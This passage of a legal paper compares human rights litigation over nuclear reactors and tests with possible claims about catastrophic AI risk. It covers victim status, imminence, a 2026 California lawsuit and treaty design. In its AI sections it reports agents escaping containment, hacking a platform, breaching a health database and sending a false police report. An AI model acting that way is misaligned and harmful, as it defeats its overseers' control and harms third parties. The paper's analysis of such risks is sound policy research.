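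The claimants might also have trouble proving the 1 in 10 figure. Too few atolls have been used for nuclear tests to show how often they collapse, so an estimate would have to come from models and expert judgement. When the experts disagreed about Mururoa, both the Commission and the Committee declined to choose between them.

The Luxembourg court's victim test in *Danielsson* would exclude these people even if the danger were proven and close, because the accident would threaten everyone equally. The Committee's test would not exclude them if it requires each person to show only a danger to her own life.

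### The Swiss neighbours who wanted a court

In November 1990, the company that ran the Mühleberg nuclear power station in the canton of Berne asked to extend its operating licence indefinitely and to produce 10 per cent more power. Ten people who lived within about five kilometres objected. They argued that the station had serious, irreparable construction defects, and attached several expert opinions. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided such applications itself, and nobody could appeal its decisions. In December 1992 it dismissed the objections and extended the licence for ten years, subject to safeguards.

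The neighbours relied on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives people the right to a tribunal when a decision determines their civil rights. They did not ask the European Court of Human Rights to close the reactor. Article 6 applies only if there is a genuine and serious dispute about a right that national law recognises, and the outcome is directly decisive for that right.

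The European Court of Human Rights accepted most of their argument. It agreed that they were victims for this purpose, because the Federal Council had treated their objections as admissible. It also found that Swiss law recognised their right to adequate protection from nuclear risks, that the dispute was genuine and serious, and that the technical complexity of the case did not in itself prevent Article 6 from applying.

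But the Court held, by twelve votes to eight, that the decision on the licence was not directly decisive for the neighbours' rights, because they had not proved that they themselves faced a danger from the station that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent". The Commission had found a violation by sixteen votes to twelve.

Judge Pettiti, joined by six of the other dissenters, objected that the majority had not explained why the neighbours had to prove an imminent danger at the outset, when they had wanted a court to assess how serious the danger was. He asked whether radiation had to reach local people before they could use a remedy. He also quoted the neighbours' argument about iodine tablets, which reduce the body's uptake of radioactive iodine. The authorities had already given tablets to people in the zone nearest the reactor, while people further away would receive them only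 after an incident. This was good evidence that the neighbours faced a greater danger than the general public, although it did not show that an accident was imminent.

The neighbours of another Swiss reactor, Beznau II, then tried to meet the Court's test with better evidence. An institute in Darmstadt, Germany, had examined the plant for them and reported specific deficiencies, such as some backup safety components that were neither physically separate nor protected from fire. It concluded that Switzerland accepted risks that other central European countries would no longer tolerate. The Commission split fifteen to fifteen, and its acting president used his tie-breaking vote against the neighbours.

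In April 2000 the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against them, by twelve votes to five. It noted that two Swiss safety bodies independent of the operator had assessed the plant. International inspectors had praised its condition and recommended further improvements. The judges did not think the Darmstadt report showed an imminent danger.

They added that the neighbours were partly challenging nuclear energy itself, and that how best to regulate it "is a policy decision for each Contracting State". The neighbours had invited this response by telling the Court that every nuclear power station endangers health even in normal operation. But they had also made a much narrower complaint about fire protection at one plant.

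Judge Foighel's 1997 dissent had distinguished the political decision to use nuclear power from the legal question of whether a particular reactor meets the conditions in the country's own law, which a court can review. The majority came close to accepting this. In the Mühleberg case, they described the Federal Council's review of the licence as more like a judicial act than a general policy decision, and in the Beznau case they adopted the same reasoning before turning to the argument about policy.

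The five dissenters in 2000 thought it "virtually impossible to prove imminent danger in the case of inherently dangerous installations", since past nuclear disasters had been unforeseeable, or at least unforeseen. They also thought a Swiss court should have decided whether the link between the reactor and the neighbours was close enough. Because no Swiss court could do so, the European Court had to assess the technical evidence itself, as a court of first instance would.

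### No court at home, no victim abroad

The Swiss judgments are hard to reconcile with the Port Hope decision. The Committee told E.H.P. to go to the Canadian courts before complaining to an international body, but the European Court told the Swiss neighbours that they had no right to a court unless they could show the danger was imminent.

The two rules do not strictly contradict each other, because complainants need to exhaust only the remedies that exist. Someone with no access to a court at home could go straight to an international body, but would probably lose there because the danger was not imminent. A serious danger that is not imminent may therefore never get an independent hearing, either nationally or internationally.

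Switzerland's arguments to the European Court show the difficulty. The government said that the neighbours had no right to a court under Article 6, but also that they should have brought a civil action, in which a court might have ordered the reactor to close. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this. The judges did not decide the second argument, which was doubtful because, under the Swiss Federal Court's case law, only the federal licensing authorities could consider the safety of nuclear power stations.

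To close this gap, the Beznau neighbours sensibly argued that a serious risk should be enough to get a hearing, even if a court would need proof of imminent danger before shutting the plant. Otherwise, people would have to prove their whole case before a court would hear it.

A court could have adopted this proposal without letting almost anyone sue, by using the workable limit the Federal Council had already found. The Beznau application attracted more than 18,400 objections, over 99 per cent of them photocopies. The Council heard people who lived in the zone nearest the plant and excluded people in Austria, whose risk was not significantly higher than the general population's.

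### Sound rules, bad rules or bad claims?

One defence of these outcomes is that nuclear policy belongs to elected governments and parliaments. Trechsel (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Mr. S. Trechsel*, argued for himself and five other members of the Commission that Article 6 did not apply to the Mühleberg dispute. He stressed that licensing a nuclear power station was a matter of national importance and heated public debate. Swiss voters had decided some of these questions directly in September 1990, when they approved a moratorium on building new nuclear plants but rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power.

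This is a strong defence of the results in the missile cases. The Dutch parliament had voted on the missile treaty, and the Committee had no good way to judge whether deterrence made Dutch people safer. Venier likewise lists the possible impact on the separation of powers as one difficulty in developing positive obligations.

The argument is weaker where the people at risk had little political influence. French Polynesians made up well under 1 per cent of France's population when President Chirac resumed the tests. The argument is also no reason for a court to avoid checking whether officials have followed a safety law. If a parliament has made a reactor's licence conditional on protecting people, a judge who enforces that condition is carrying out the parliament's policy.

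Another explanation is that the claimants built their cases badly, as they often did. The Polynesians in *Tauira* supplied almost no documents about their health, E.H.P. had not gone to any court, and the Woensdrecht complaint treated 6,588 people as if they all faced the same danger. The Netherlands said that several of the Aalbersberg complainants were outspoken opponents of nuclear weapons who used the courts for political debate. Their motives should not have counted against them, but people who mainly want a ruling on a policy are likely to describe a danger to everyone instead of proving, as the rules require, that they are in danger themselves.

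Some claims also had little evidence behind them partly because the State held it or had never collected it. France kept the records of how it had drilled and sealed the shafts at Mururoa, and Britain had not measured most servicemen's radiation doses. This made several claims much harder to prove, although no tribunal gave the State's control of the evidence as a reason for rejecting a claim.

Bad pleading cannot be the main reason the neighbours in the Beznau case lost. The authorities published the operator's safety analysis, so the Darmstadt institute could criticise it in detail. This gave the neighbours something close to what the Commission had demanded in *Tauira*, a detailed argument that the precautions at a particular site were inadequate. The argument persuaded half of the Commission, but the Court held that it did not show an imminent danger.

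The remaining possibility is that the rules themselves are unsuited to slow or catastrophic dangers. Venier calls the Committee's handling of individual complaints about nuclear weapons "rather controversial". The European Court has since improved the rules for slow harms by asking in *Cannavacciuolo* whether the exposure, rather than the illness, is imminent. This does not help people who fear a sudden disaster, because the exposure and the deaths would come together. The dissenters' objection in 2000 still seems right for them.

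Judged by how much they contributed to the results, the causes rank roughly as follows:

1. Victim status and imminence, which decided most of the cases.
2. Weak evidence, whether because the science was disputed, the State held the records or the claimants had not documented their own situation.
3. Limits on jurisdiction, which kept out most complaints about the atmospheric tests.
4. Unused domestic remedies, which governments often raised but which seldom decided a case.
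5. Deference on defence, which mattered more in national courts than in international ones.

A less strict test of imminence would probably have changed fewer final results than this ranking suggests. The Woensdrecht complainants would probably have lost on the merits instead, as would Bordes and Temeharo.

The Swiss neighbours are the clearest exception, because they asked only for a hearing. If the Court had required only a serious danger, not an imminent one, they would have had a good chance of getting everything they asked for in Strasbourg. A Swiss judge might then have found both reactors safe enough to run, but the neighbours would have had an independent answer while any defects could still be fixed.

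## What the nuclear cases predict for claims about AI

The neighbours of the Swiss reactors did not get a hearing because they could not show that the danger they feared was imminent. People who complain that their government is letting companies build dangerous AI will face the same objection. Some legal scholars argue that the right to life already obliges governments to regulate AI, but the nuclear cases suggest that such a duty could exist for decades without anyone being able to enforce it.

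### The argument for a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that States must act now against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction.

Druzin and his colleagues begin with the danger that engineers may fail to give an AI system the goals they intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. The system may also become so capable that nobody can stop or correct it, which researchers call the control problem. If both happen, there may be no second chance. Druzin and his colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether this will happen, and that most experts who worry about it do not claim it is likely.

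Druzin and his colleagues need a rule for acting on uncertain dangers, and they take the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under a well-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, States may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Other agreements apply similar rules to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and his colleagues conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that it covers dangerous technologies.

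A principle that allows a State to act does not necessarily require it to. The argument that States must act relies partly on a 2011 opinion about seabed mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber said that a State sponsoring a mining company must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", as part of its ordinary duty of due diligence.

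The last step applies the right to life. Human rights law does not bind private companies directly, so the duty not to kill covers only AI that States develop or use. But States must also protect people from harm by others, and the European Court has extended this duty to natural disasters. In its 2018 general comment, the Committee requires States to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life and endorses a precautionary approach to climate change and environmental damage. Druzin and colleagues infer from this that States must take precautions against any grave, large-scale threat to life, even an uncertain one.

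They take the content of the duty from European Court judgments on dangerous activities. A State would have to keep assessing the risks of AI and regulate how it is licensed, operated, secured and supervised. If people died, the State would have to investigate, hold those at fault responsible and provide redress.

The article makes little use of the nuclear decisions. A footnote cites the Mühleberg judgment as an example of the restrictive approach to evidence that Druzin and his colleagues want courts to abandon. They do not discuss the Port Hope, Woensdrecht or Polynesian complaints, or L.C.B.'s case. They also cite Judge Weeramantry, who dissented when New Zealand tried in 1995 to reopen its case about French nuclear tests. He thought the State planning a dangerous activity should have to prove it safe, because that State holds most of the information. Druzin and his colleagues would apply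 the same rule to AI developers.

Weeramantry's reasoning fits the case of the Polynesians, who had to prove that France's precautions were inadequate while France held the records. But he was one of three dissenting judges. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not necessarily reverse the burden of proof.

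### Weak points in the argument

The legal status of the precautionary principle is less settled than the argument needs, as some of the article's footnotes show. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the principle still had no authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment, and others think it permits States to regulate without requiring them to.

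The Committee has not gone as far as Druzin and his colleagues would like either. Its general comment endorses precaution in a passage about the environment, but not in the separate passage on weapons of mass destruction. Druzin and his colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. That decision helps future claimants because the Committee examined a distant danger on the merits. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

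Another limitation of the European Court's judgments on dangerous activities is that they support a claim for redress much better than a claim to prevent something that has never happened. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had already killed 39 people. The applicants in *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012) had lived through a flood after the release of water from a reservoir. In both cases, the Court said only after the disaster that the authorities should have acted earlier.

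McGinnis, a critic of AI regulation whom Druzin and his colleagues quote, argues that regulating now would sacrifice sure benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Since some of those benefits are medical, a government could argue that slowing AI down would also lead to deaths. Druzin and his colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

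That is a good answer on policy, because a cure delayed by five years is a smaller loss than extinction, but it is weaker in court. In *Operation Dismantle*, Chief Justice Dickson thought that missile tests might as easily prevent a war as cause one. A judge equally unsure about the effects of AI regulation would have no basis for finding a violation.

Even if Druzin and his colleagues are right about the duty to regulate, somebody has to be able to enforce it. They suggest that campaigners could test the duty before human rights bodies, and they note that climate campaigners have already used these bodies. But they do not examine who would count as a victim, the question that decided most of the nuclear cases.

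### A warning from the UN's human rights chief

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He called for "cast-iron guarantees" of its safety, and for the countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on "red lines". Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that he did not specify the risks. A spokeswoman mentioned damage to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. Türk also wanted binding rules and independent verification, the UN's news service reported in Global Issues' *AI*.

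The speech resembles General Comment 14, in which the Committee condemned nuclear weapons in 1984 without giving anyone a remedy. The speech has less legal weight, because the High Commissioner does not interpret the Covenant. A claimant would mainly use it as evidence of what a State knew or should have foreseen, since the duty to protect life covers such dangers. Few governments could claim to have had no warning after September 2026.

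### Where a claim could be brought

The table shows which procedures individuals can use in four of the main AI-developing States. The information on the Optional Protocol comes from the United Nations treaty database as of May 2026.

| State | Covenant | Optional Protocol | European Convention | Where an individual could bring a right-to-life complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party since 1992 | Not a party | Not a party | Neither the Committee nor the European Court |
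| China | Signed in 1998, not ratified | Not a party | Not a party | Neither the Committee nor the European Court |
| United Kingdom | Party | Not a party | Party | The European Court |
| France | Party | Party since 1984, with a reservation | Party | The Committee or the European Court, but not both |

Individuals therefore cannot bring claims to either body against China or the United States, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. China signed the Covenant, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*, but signing did not make it a party. The United States ratified it but declared that its main provisions were not self-executing, so Americans cannot rely on them directly in US courts either. They can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can only make recommendations.

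France's reservation prevents the UN Human Rights Committee from considering a matter that another international body has already considered. Someone with a complaint about a French AI company would therefore have to choose between the Committee in Geneva and the European human rights system in Strasbourg, as the Polynesians had to.

Suppose a resident of Lyon fears a model that a company is training in Texas. Druzin and colleagues argue that a State is responsible for dangers that cross its borders, and cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court. The European Court takes a narrower view, and in *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) it refused to let young people in Portugal complain about other European States' greenhouse gas emissions. The resident of Lyon could bring a complaint only against France, for example for allowing people to use the model there, but France cannot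 stop the training.

It would be easier to bring a complaint against the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, or South Korea, which makes much of the memory the AI industry uses, because both have joined the Optional Protocol. But a complaint about their exports would have to link them to a death through a chipmaker, an AI developer and an accident, and the claim in *Operation Dismantle* failed on a shorter causal chain.

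### The San Francisco lawsuit

American residents cannot take a right-to-life claim to the Committee or the European Court, so it is unsurprising that a major attempt to stop frontier AI development relies on California business law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

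The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups say the unlawful practices include building systems that improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had responded, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

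Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with recent incidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) left the environment meant to contain them and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. Other agents entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

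The groups avoid two of the problems that defeated the nuclear complainants. They are suing the developers, so they do not have to show that a government failed in its duty, and they do not have to show that anybody's life is in imminent danger. But Californian law has its own version of the victim rule. Until 2004, anyone could sue under this statute on behalf of the general public, which made it close to an *actio popularis*. Voters then restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice they were challenging. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition if it has had to spend its own resources countering the practice. The four groups may well meet it, unlike the Italian environmental associations, which the European Court rejected outright.

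They will probably find it harder to get what they asked for. A judge who stopped five companies from developing new models would be setting national policy for a major industry, and courts applying this statute can decline to interfere in complex economic questions. Developers elsewhere would also carry on. The incidents would much better support a narrower order requiring better containment of agents, since breaking into other people's computers is already illegal. A request for that order would also be closer to the specific complaint about precautions that the Commission asked for in *Tauira*, though the order would fall well short of a freeze.

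### How AI differs from bombs and waste

France itself exploded the bombs at Mururoa, and Canada owned the company that had polluted Port Hope. But private companies develop most of the leading AI models, so a claimant against a State usually has to rely on the weaker duty to protect. This makes a claim harder, but it can still succeed. Italy lost the case over dumping around Naples even though criminals and private businesses did much of it.

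AI companies also publish warnings about their own products, which nuclear States seldom did. The San Francisco complaint takes much of its evidence of danger from the defendants' own statements. General warnings are limited as evidence, because a chief executive's estimate is an opinion and does not show what a particular model will do. Companies may also disclose less if their warnings are used against them in lawsuits.

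Harm from AI would often appear quickly. Radiation victims' cancers took years to appear and looked like any others, while a hospital would know within minutes if its computers failed. Software can also record what it did, but those records may belong to the developer, and they do not always show what caused the harm. Suppose terrorists had a 2 per cent chance of making a working pathogen by themselves and a 3 per cent chance with a model's help. If they used the model and succeeded, the probability that its help made the difference would be one in three, so relatives who had to prove that this was more likely than not would lose.

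A claim about human extinction can only be brought beforehand, when it will look speculative, because afterwards nobody would be left to sue. By contrast, the Port Hope residents, the test veterans and the Italian applicants could all complain after years of exposure because most people survived it.

### Four claims tested

This table lists hypothetical claims against the United Kingdom or France. The predictions assume that the European Court and the Committee keep applying their present tests.

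| Claim | Main obstacle | Nearest nuclear case | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the training of a frontier model | Danger neither imminent nor specific to the claimant | *E.W.* | Inadmissible | Very high |
| Require licensing or outside testing | The same, plus the State's freedom to choose its methods | *Athanassoglou* | Fails, unless the claimant is close to one hazardous system | Fairly high |
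| Obtain State-held evaluations and incident records | Secrecy, and the claimant's connection with the danger | *McGinley and Egan* | Can succeed for people whom an incident has affected | Moderate |
| Get redress after deaths | Showing that the State neglected a foreseeable danger | *L.C.B.* | Reaches the merits; could go either way there | High on the first point, low on the second |

### Halting a training run

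Suppose a woman in London asks the British courts, and then the European Court, to make the government stop a company from training its most capable model yet. She says the model may escape control and kill everyone, including her.

She would have better evidence of a large personal risk than most of the nuclear claimants. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That need not mean that she dies, and one training run is only part of the danger, but even if his figure is divided by a hundred to allow for this, her risk is 1 in 400. That is fifty times the risk from a dose of 1 mSv, which is 1 in 20,000 on the usual assumption. A judge might well reject Amodei's figure, but could hardly call the danger trivial when the head of a leading developer puts it so high.

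She would almost certainly lose anyway, because the European Court, like the Committee, looks for an imminent danger to the claimant herself. She could not say when the accident would happen or why it threatened her more than her neighbours.

She would also face Chief Justice Dickson's question about what others would do. If the British run stopped, a company in another country might train a similar model with less care, and she might be no safer. The Court might not reach this argument, but it would make judges reluctant to relax the imminence test for her.

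Claimants are also unlikely to win a halt while their case is pending. In 1995 the Committee refused to ask France to delay its nuclear tests, and the tests were over before it ruled. A training run could just as easily finish before a ruling. Finishing the tests made the case against them pointless, but a court could still order a company to delete a trained model or keep it switched off, unless someone had already copied or released it.

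Her prospects would improve if the government's own testers had reported that this model repeatedly broke out of containment and the company had kept training it. She could then argue, as *Tauira* allows, that specific precautions were so poor that harm had become probable. Without such evidence, her claim seems unlikely to be declared admissible.

### Licences and outside tests

A claim that Britain must license frontier models, or have independent experts test them, has more support in the case law. The European Court has said that States must regulate dangerous activities, including by licensing and supervising them. The claimant would also be asking for much less than a ban.

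The Beznau case is the best guide to what would happen next, since the reactor's neighbours lost even though they had an expert report on specific defects. The Court left nuclear regulation to each State, and it would probably give governments at least as much freedom over AI, where experts agree less about what makes a good safety test.

Switzerland could answer that two independent safety bodies had examined the reactor. A State that left all AI testing to the developers could not say the same, and after *Cannavacciuolo* it could not rely on uncertainty about a danger it had never investigated. France could point to the European Union's AI Act, which bans some systems and places obligations on developers according to risk. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly address extinction, but the Court would be unlikely to find a violation merely because a law covered most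 dangers but not the worst one.

An association could not easily bring the case instead, because the European Court has limited that exception to climate change.

The best claimant would be someone close to a particular system. A patient on a ward where an AI agent controls the drug pumps could say that she was exposed every day and that nobody independent had checked the agent. Her position would be much the same as that of a family living beside the fence at Woensdrecht, except that she would not have to predict what an enemy would do. If she won, though, the likely result would be rules for hospital software, which a State could comply with without doing anything about frontier training.

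If a parliament has already made testing compulsory, the claimant may not need to rely on the right to life, because a national judge can check whether officials applied the law. Judge Foighel thought a Swiss court should have done this for the Mühleberg nuclear power plant.

### Evaluations and incident records

Under *McGinley and Egan*, people involved in a government's hazardous activities must have an effective way to obtain information about the effects on their health. A claimant relying on this rule does not have to prove that the danger was imminent or that it made her ill.

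The reasoning in the servicemen's cases would have to be extended to cover AI, because the servicemen had taken part in the government's own tests, whereas a company would usually have built the AI system. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which Druzin and colleagues cite for its support of precaution, suggests that this difference need not matter. The European Court found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life of people living near a gold mine, because it had neither properly assessed the risks nor informed the public. *Cannavacciuolo* also suggests that a state may have to inform the public about dangers it did not create.

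The claimant would still need a connection to the danger. Someone whose medical records an agent had copied, or whose hospital had shut down after an attack, could probably ask what the State knew about the incident. A member of the public who wanted every safety evaluation the government held would do better to use freedom of information law. If the State was France, she could also complain to the Committee, which reads the Covenant's article on free expression as including access to information held by public bodies.

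Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than it was for the veterans. Publishing the reading on a serviceman's radiation badge endangers nobody, but a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain instructions for making one. Governments would also cite trade secrets. A court might accept a summary, or let a cleared expert read the full version. If the court accepted the government's word that the withheld material was irrelevant, the claimant would be no better off than McGinley was in 1998.

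Claimants should use every request procedure before they sue. McGinley and Egan lost because they had not used one, while Thomas Roche won after requesting records for years. A right to records will not help claimants if the State never tested the model or never wrote down what happened.

### Redress after deaths

Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's systems and twelve patients die. Their relatives could bring an international claim under the right to life without having to show that a risk was imminent. They would first have to go to the national courts, where suing the developer or the hospital might get them everything they wanted. If it did not, they would have a good chance of an international ruling on the merits.

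They would then have to show that the State had not done what could reasonably have been required of it. L.C.B. failed on this point because officials in the late 1960s had no good reason to think that her father's service endangered her. A government in 2026 would have trouble making that argument about AI in general, given Türk's speech, the companies' warnings and the incidents already on record. It could still say that nobody had foreseen this kind of failure, or that it had taken sensible precautions, since the Court does not expect a State to prevent every death.

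The relatives' strongest complaint might be about the investigation. A State must investigate deaths that may have involved official failings. If the State let the company keep or delete the logs and never found out what the agent had done, the relatives could win without proving that better regulation would have saved anyone. Druzin and colleagues add that going ahead despite a grave and unpredictable risk should increase developers' responsibility.

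Such a claim would do most to prevent a catastrophe if a smaller disaster came first and the ruling forced a State to regulate before a larger one. But the smaller disaster may not come first.

### What treaty drafters could take from the cases

An AI treaty could change most of the rules that defeated the nuclear claimants, at least for the States that joined it. Its drafters could start with the rules on standing. Judges fear that if everyone is a victim, everyone will sue, and the 18,400 objections to the Beznau licence show that this fear is realistic. A treaty could let a limited number of qualified organisations bring complaints on the public's behalf. It could go further and follow the Aarhus Convention on environmental rights (1998), whose parties set up a compliance committee in 2002 that accepts complaints from members of the public who are not victims.

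The Beznau neighbours suggested another useful rule: a serious danger should be enough to get a hearing, even if only an imminent danger justifies closing the plant. For AI, an independent body would examine the evidence early, while a developer could still change its plans, and would reserve its power to stop projects for the most dangerous cases.

The British tests show why a treaty should require developers and governments to measure risks and keep the results. The armed forces never measured most servicemen's radiation doses, and nearly seventy years later the veterans are still arguing about them. An AI treaty could require logs of training runs, safety tests and serious incidents, and set how long developers must keep them. If a record was missing, the developer or the State should have to explain why and show that the danger was low. Otherwise a company could protect itself by not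 testing. The treaty should also treat a failure to test more severely than a reported bad result, so that honest companies are not worse off.

Neither the Commission nor the Committee would decide whether the rock at Mururoa might collapse. The main scientific study of the atolls appeared two years after the last test. A permanent scientific body could have examined them earlier if France had let it in. For AI, such a body would need a legal right to access unreleased models, since France kept the European Commission's inspectors out of some facilities in Polynesia. It should give its findings as probabilities and record disagreements, so that a tribunal does not treat a disputed risk as zero. It could also provide the independent verification that Türk called for.

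A treaty could tie interim measures to the scientific body's findings. If the body reported a serious danger, the developer would have to pause for a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, while a tribunal decided whether to extend the pause. France argued in Luxembourg that any suspension would end its test programme for good, but an AI developer can usually save a partly trained model and resume later, so a short pause would cost money without destroying the project. Rivals might try to use the procedure to slow each other down, which is a reason to let the scientific body, not complainants, trigger it.

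The early results of the French compensation law suggest that a presumption of causation does little to help people who have already been harmed if the defendant can rebut it with its own estimates. A treaty could instead list the circumstances in which a developer must pay, such as when its AI agent has broken into a system that then failed. It could also presume causation whenever the developer has not kept the agent's logs. Some developers would pay for harm they did not cause, so the list should cover only events where a causal link is likely.

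Compensation also requires somebody with enough money to pay it. Treaties on civil nuclear power make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance, usually up to a limit. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that ordinary insurance might not be enough for an AI catastrophe, so States would probably have to cover the shortfall or make developers pay into a fund in advance. If States set up the fund before an accident, developers would at least have to count some of the danger as a cost when deciding what to build.
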